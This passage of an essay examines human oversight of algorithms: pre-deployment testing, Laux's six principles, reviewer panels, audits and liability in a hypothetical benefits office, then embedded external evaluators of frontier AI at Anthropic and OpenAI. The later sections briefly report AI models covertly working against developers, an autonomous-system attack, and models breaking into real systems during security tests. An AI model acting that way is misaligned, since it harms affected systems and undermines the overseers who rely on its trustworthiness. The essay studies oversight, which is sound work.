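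Next, the agency must show that its planned oversight works. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on ordinary people to find obvious problems, then testing the staff who will oversee the system. The agency should adopt the system only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can oversee it. It must also plan how to monitor the system's use afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group than another.

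Finally, the agency publishes its report and seeks approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before a department there uses a surveillance technology, it must report the planned use and its effects to the city council, which discusses the report in public and then accepts or rejects it. State and federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and justify the final version. Courts often check whether the agency responded to the comments.

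If our benefits office had to do this, councillors would learn about the 12 weekly wrongful refusals before any happened. They could reject the software or tell the office to improve its review. If the office skipped the tests and used a flawed system anyway, Green would not let the office's leaders blame caseworkers for failing at a job they should never have been given. Caseworkers would still answer for some failures, but how they were judged would depend partly on whether anyone could reasonably have done better.

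The process would be expensive. A small office cannot run its own experiments. Several offices could share results for the same software, but Green also cites evidence that people's use of an algorithm depends on local details. Laux, who supports the idea, warns that a confident report could hide that somebody had to choose a standard of fairness before anyone could test for it.

Councillors could also approve proposals without proper scrutiny. A council with 30 items on its agenda may approve a 200-page report based only on its summary, and people who depend on benefits may have little time to attend and object. Green accepts that involving the public properly is an unsolved problem. None of the policies Green examined required an agency to test people and algorithms together before deployment, so there is little practical evidence of how well the full process would work.

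### Laux's six principles in a benefits office

Green's process mostly governs the decision to adopt a system. Laux focuses more on the people who oversee it afterwards, and borrows from a theory of democracy. Constitutions provide for elections, courts and limits on power because officials may be incompetent or selfish. Citizens can then trust the government because it does not depend on their trust. Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust" and derives six principles from it, mainly for public bodies.

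*Justification* addresses both poor competence and bad incentives. The office must show that its caseworkers and auditors can do their jobs, and should test them under normal working conditions. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong refusals in a quiet room but 40% when they have a quota to meet, they have the knowledge, but the quota makes it harder to use.

*Periodical mandates* limit how long an overseer keeps the role. They address the incentives of second-degree overseers, such as an outside auditor who goes easy on the office in the hope of another contract. The office could change its auditor every three years, but each new auditor would have to learn the system from the beginning, so Laux would combine rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Overlapping the old and new auditors for a few months would also help, though the office would have to pay both.

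*Collective decisions* protect against one person's bad motives, as a jury does. A caseworker who dislikes a claimant could not refuse the claim alone. Groups may also judge better than individuals if their members bring different knowledge, but they can amplify each other's mistakes, so Laux is less confident about this benefit. (The Right to Override Act's committee of staff and managers is a weak version of the idea, since it could only advise.)

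In *limited competence of institutions*, "competence" means legal power. The limit is aimed at second-degree overseers who might try to extend their power or avoid scrutiny. The department that buys the software should not choose the auditor, and the auditor should not decide appeals. Laux also suggests letting several oversight providers compete, which might raise their skill. That seems risky where the office picks the provider, because providers may win its business most easily by finding fewer problems.

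*Justiciability and accountability* mean that people can challenge a decision and hold someone responsible for it. An appeal can correct an error that a caseworker lacked the knowledge to spot or had a reason to ignore. Laux also raises the possibility of making overseers liable for negligent or deliberate failures, which would cover auditors as well. Under the threshold rule, this liability could lead caseworkers to approve more refusals if they were taken to court more often for needless overrides than for wrong approvals.

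*Transparency* supports the other five. The office should disclose whether a person really reviews each refusal, whether that person uses AI to do it, and how well its reviewers did in tests. Claimants must be able to understand these disclosures. "A trained officer caught four in ten wrong refusals in our last test" would be more informative than a promise of meaningful human oversight.

Laux considers the principles more reliable against bad incentives than against a lack of competence, and thinks periodical mandates can make competence worse. This seems right, since changing an office's auditor does not teach a caseworker to interpret a medical report.

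### Whether a second reviewer helps

Adding reviewers can even reduce the number of errors an office catches, depending on how they combine their decisions. Suppose three caseworkers review every recommended refusal, each as good as the one in the example, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Who must object to stop a refusal | Wrong refusals stopped, of 20 | Correct refusals overturned, of 180 |
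|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 8 | 9 |
| Any one of three | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| At least two of three | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.02 |

The majority vote stops fewer wrong refusals than one caseworker does. Voting helps a group only when its members are usually right about that kind of case, and these caseworkers miss 60% of the wrong refusals. The vote does prevent most needless overrides. If wrongly refusing someone does far more harm than wrongly paying someone, the office should let any one reviewer stop a refusal.

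At 20 minutes per review, three caseworkers would spend 200 hours a week on this instead of 67. If they tend to miss the same errors, the extra time brings less benefit than the table suggests. The same tendency would limit the benefit of the AI Act's two-person check on face matches. Laux adds that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and would want a third if that check is meant to increase competence.

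A second reviewer may also make the first one lazier. With two caseworkers, either of whom can stop a refusal, the share of wrong refusals stopped should rise from 40% to 64%:

1 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.64

If each relies on the other and catches only 25%, the result is:

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.44

The office then pays a second salary to stop less than one more wrong refusal a week.

There is some evidence that this happens. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid had not announced, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Because the crew members worked together,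 the result is weaker evidence about reviewers who decide separately. It also does not show whether crew members felt they shared the blame or just made the same mistakes.

The Detroit arrest is another warning that adding a second overseer may not prevent a mistake. The police disciplined a commanding officer as well as the detective, so at least two people were in a position to question the match, yet the arrest still took place.

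An office can test whether caseworkers are less careful when they know a colleague will check after them. It can seed the same wrong recommendations into their work and into the work of caseworkers who review alone. If those with a colleague checking after them catch fewer, they are relying on each other to find the errors. The office could hide the first decision from the second reviewer and also give the two reviewers different tasks. If one checked the medical evidence and the other checked the income records, it would be harder for either to assume that the other had done their work.

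For its "mandatory" investigations, Allegheny County sent only overrides to a second person, so nobody checked the approvals. The office should also avoid this. Green lists this kind of rule among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

### Audit, liability and refusing to deploy

An audit takes much less time than a panel, but it estimates the error rate instead of adding reviewers to every case. After the single caseworker's review, the office sends out 183 refusals a week, of which 12, or 6.6%, are wrong. If two outside experts each reviewed the same 400 refusals once a year, at 45 minutes per refusal, the audit would take 600 hours, compared with about 6,900 for adding two caseworkers to every review. It would estimate the error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

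But the sample would contain only about 26 of the year's 624 wrongful refusals. The other people wrongly refused get nothing unless the office finds the cause and reopens similar cases. An audit is most useful for errors with a common cause, such as software that misreads the income of everyone paid weekly. If the mistakes have nothing in common, auditors can report how many there are but can't tell which other cases are affected.

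The auditors need access to the records, including the claims the office approved, and must be able to publish unwelcome results. Someone at the office also needs the authority to act on those results.

Liability leaves the office or its software provider to decide how to prevent errors, and makes it pay when prevention fails. This suits cases where outsiders don't know enough to prescribe a method. Its weakness is that most victims have to notice the error and act. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $3,000, and one in ten of those affected wins compensation. The office's expected cost is:

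0.10 × $3,000 = $300

The office has a financial reason to spend only up to $300 to prevent an error that costs someone else $3,000. Green makes a similar point about the right to demand human intervention after an automated decision, which many people lack the means or knowledge to use. Legislators could multiply the damages, or make the office reopen every similar case once one claimant has won.

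Who pays for errors also affects who tries to prevent them. Only the provider can repair software that misreads a payslip, but the office sets the caseworkers' quota. If one of them bears the whole cost, the other has less reason to prevent errors. The law does not always make either of them liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a benefit that someone should have received. Claimants would need another route, such as an appeal or a claim against the public authority.

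Not deploying the system removes its errors, but whether that helps depends on how well caseworkers do without it. If caseworkers on their own would wrongly refuse 25 people a week, going back to manual work would harm 13 more people a week than keeping the software with its weak review. If they would wrongly refuse five, going back would harm seven fewer. An office that never measured how often its caseworkers wrongly refused people before it bought the system cannot tell which is true.

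There is usually a middle option. The office could let the software approve straightforward claims and have caseworkers decide the rest without seeing a recommendation. Green stresses that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo. The office might gain more from a shorter form or five more caseworkers than from the software, and both are easier to oversee.

### Assessors inside AI companies

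A city council can at least ask to see a benefits office's files, but much of what matters about the most capable AI models happens inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot see it.

In the past, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that came to light in the summer of 2026. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access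 as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to be one of those evaluators, but the argument does not depend on who does the evaluating.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

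OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

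| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Own report, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
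| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Dependence | Anthropic provides access, equipment and workspace | OpenAI provides access, tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |

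METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent information.

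OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it does not have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

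The rules on conversations could keep some problems hidden. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. That is a sensible protection against rumours, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. But if the engineer is not on the list of pre-approved employees, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who fears retaliation would probably say nothing.

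The ban on publishing results about internal models covers the models that Apollo worries about most. Transluce will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access or redaction to the committee. It will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

### What access has produced so far

OpenAI's assessors have only just started, so the evidence comes from METR's work on Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read little beyond Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no employee-like access. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

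Even this limited access was useful. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

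In November METR published two reviews based on much more non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

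So METR saw more in November, but readers could check less of its reasoning. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, and it described what was missing where it could. That is better than not disclosing the redactions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. This matters more because METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second group of experts who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

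Outside scrutiny can also help before anyone writes a review. Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed.

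Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, because the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of these staff, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

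Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. METR's published doubts about Anthropic's safety case also count against the idea that METR merely approves what it sees. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if unpaid.

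Laux's remedy of rotating assessors would be difficult here, because few organisations have the skills. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran with four companies. Having several clients makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but a blind spot at METR could then affect the assessment of most of the leading companies. A law could give assessors a right of access that companies cannot withdraw, and let a regulator read the unredacted reports and appoint a second team to check them.

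The assessors are far better informed than the public, but their job is to report, and they cannot halt a model's training or use. The company's executives and board make that decision, and they would bear the commercial cost of stopping. They need to understand the findings, have time to consider them before the next release, and be willing to act on bad news.
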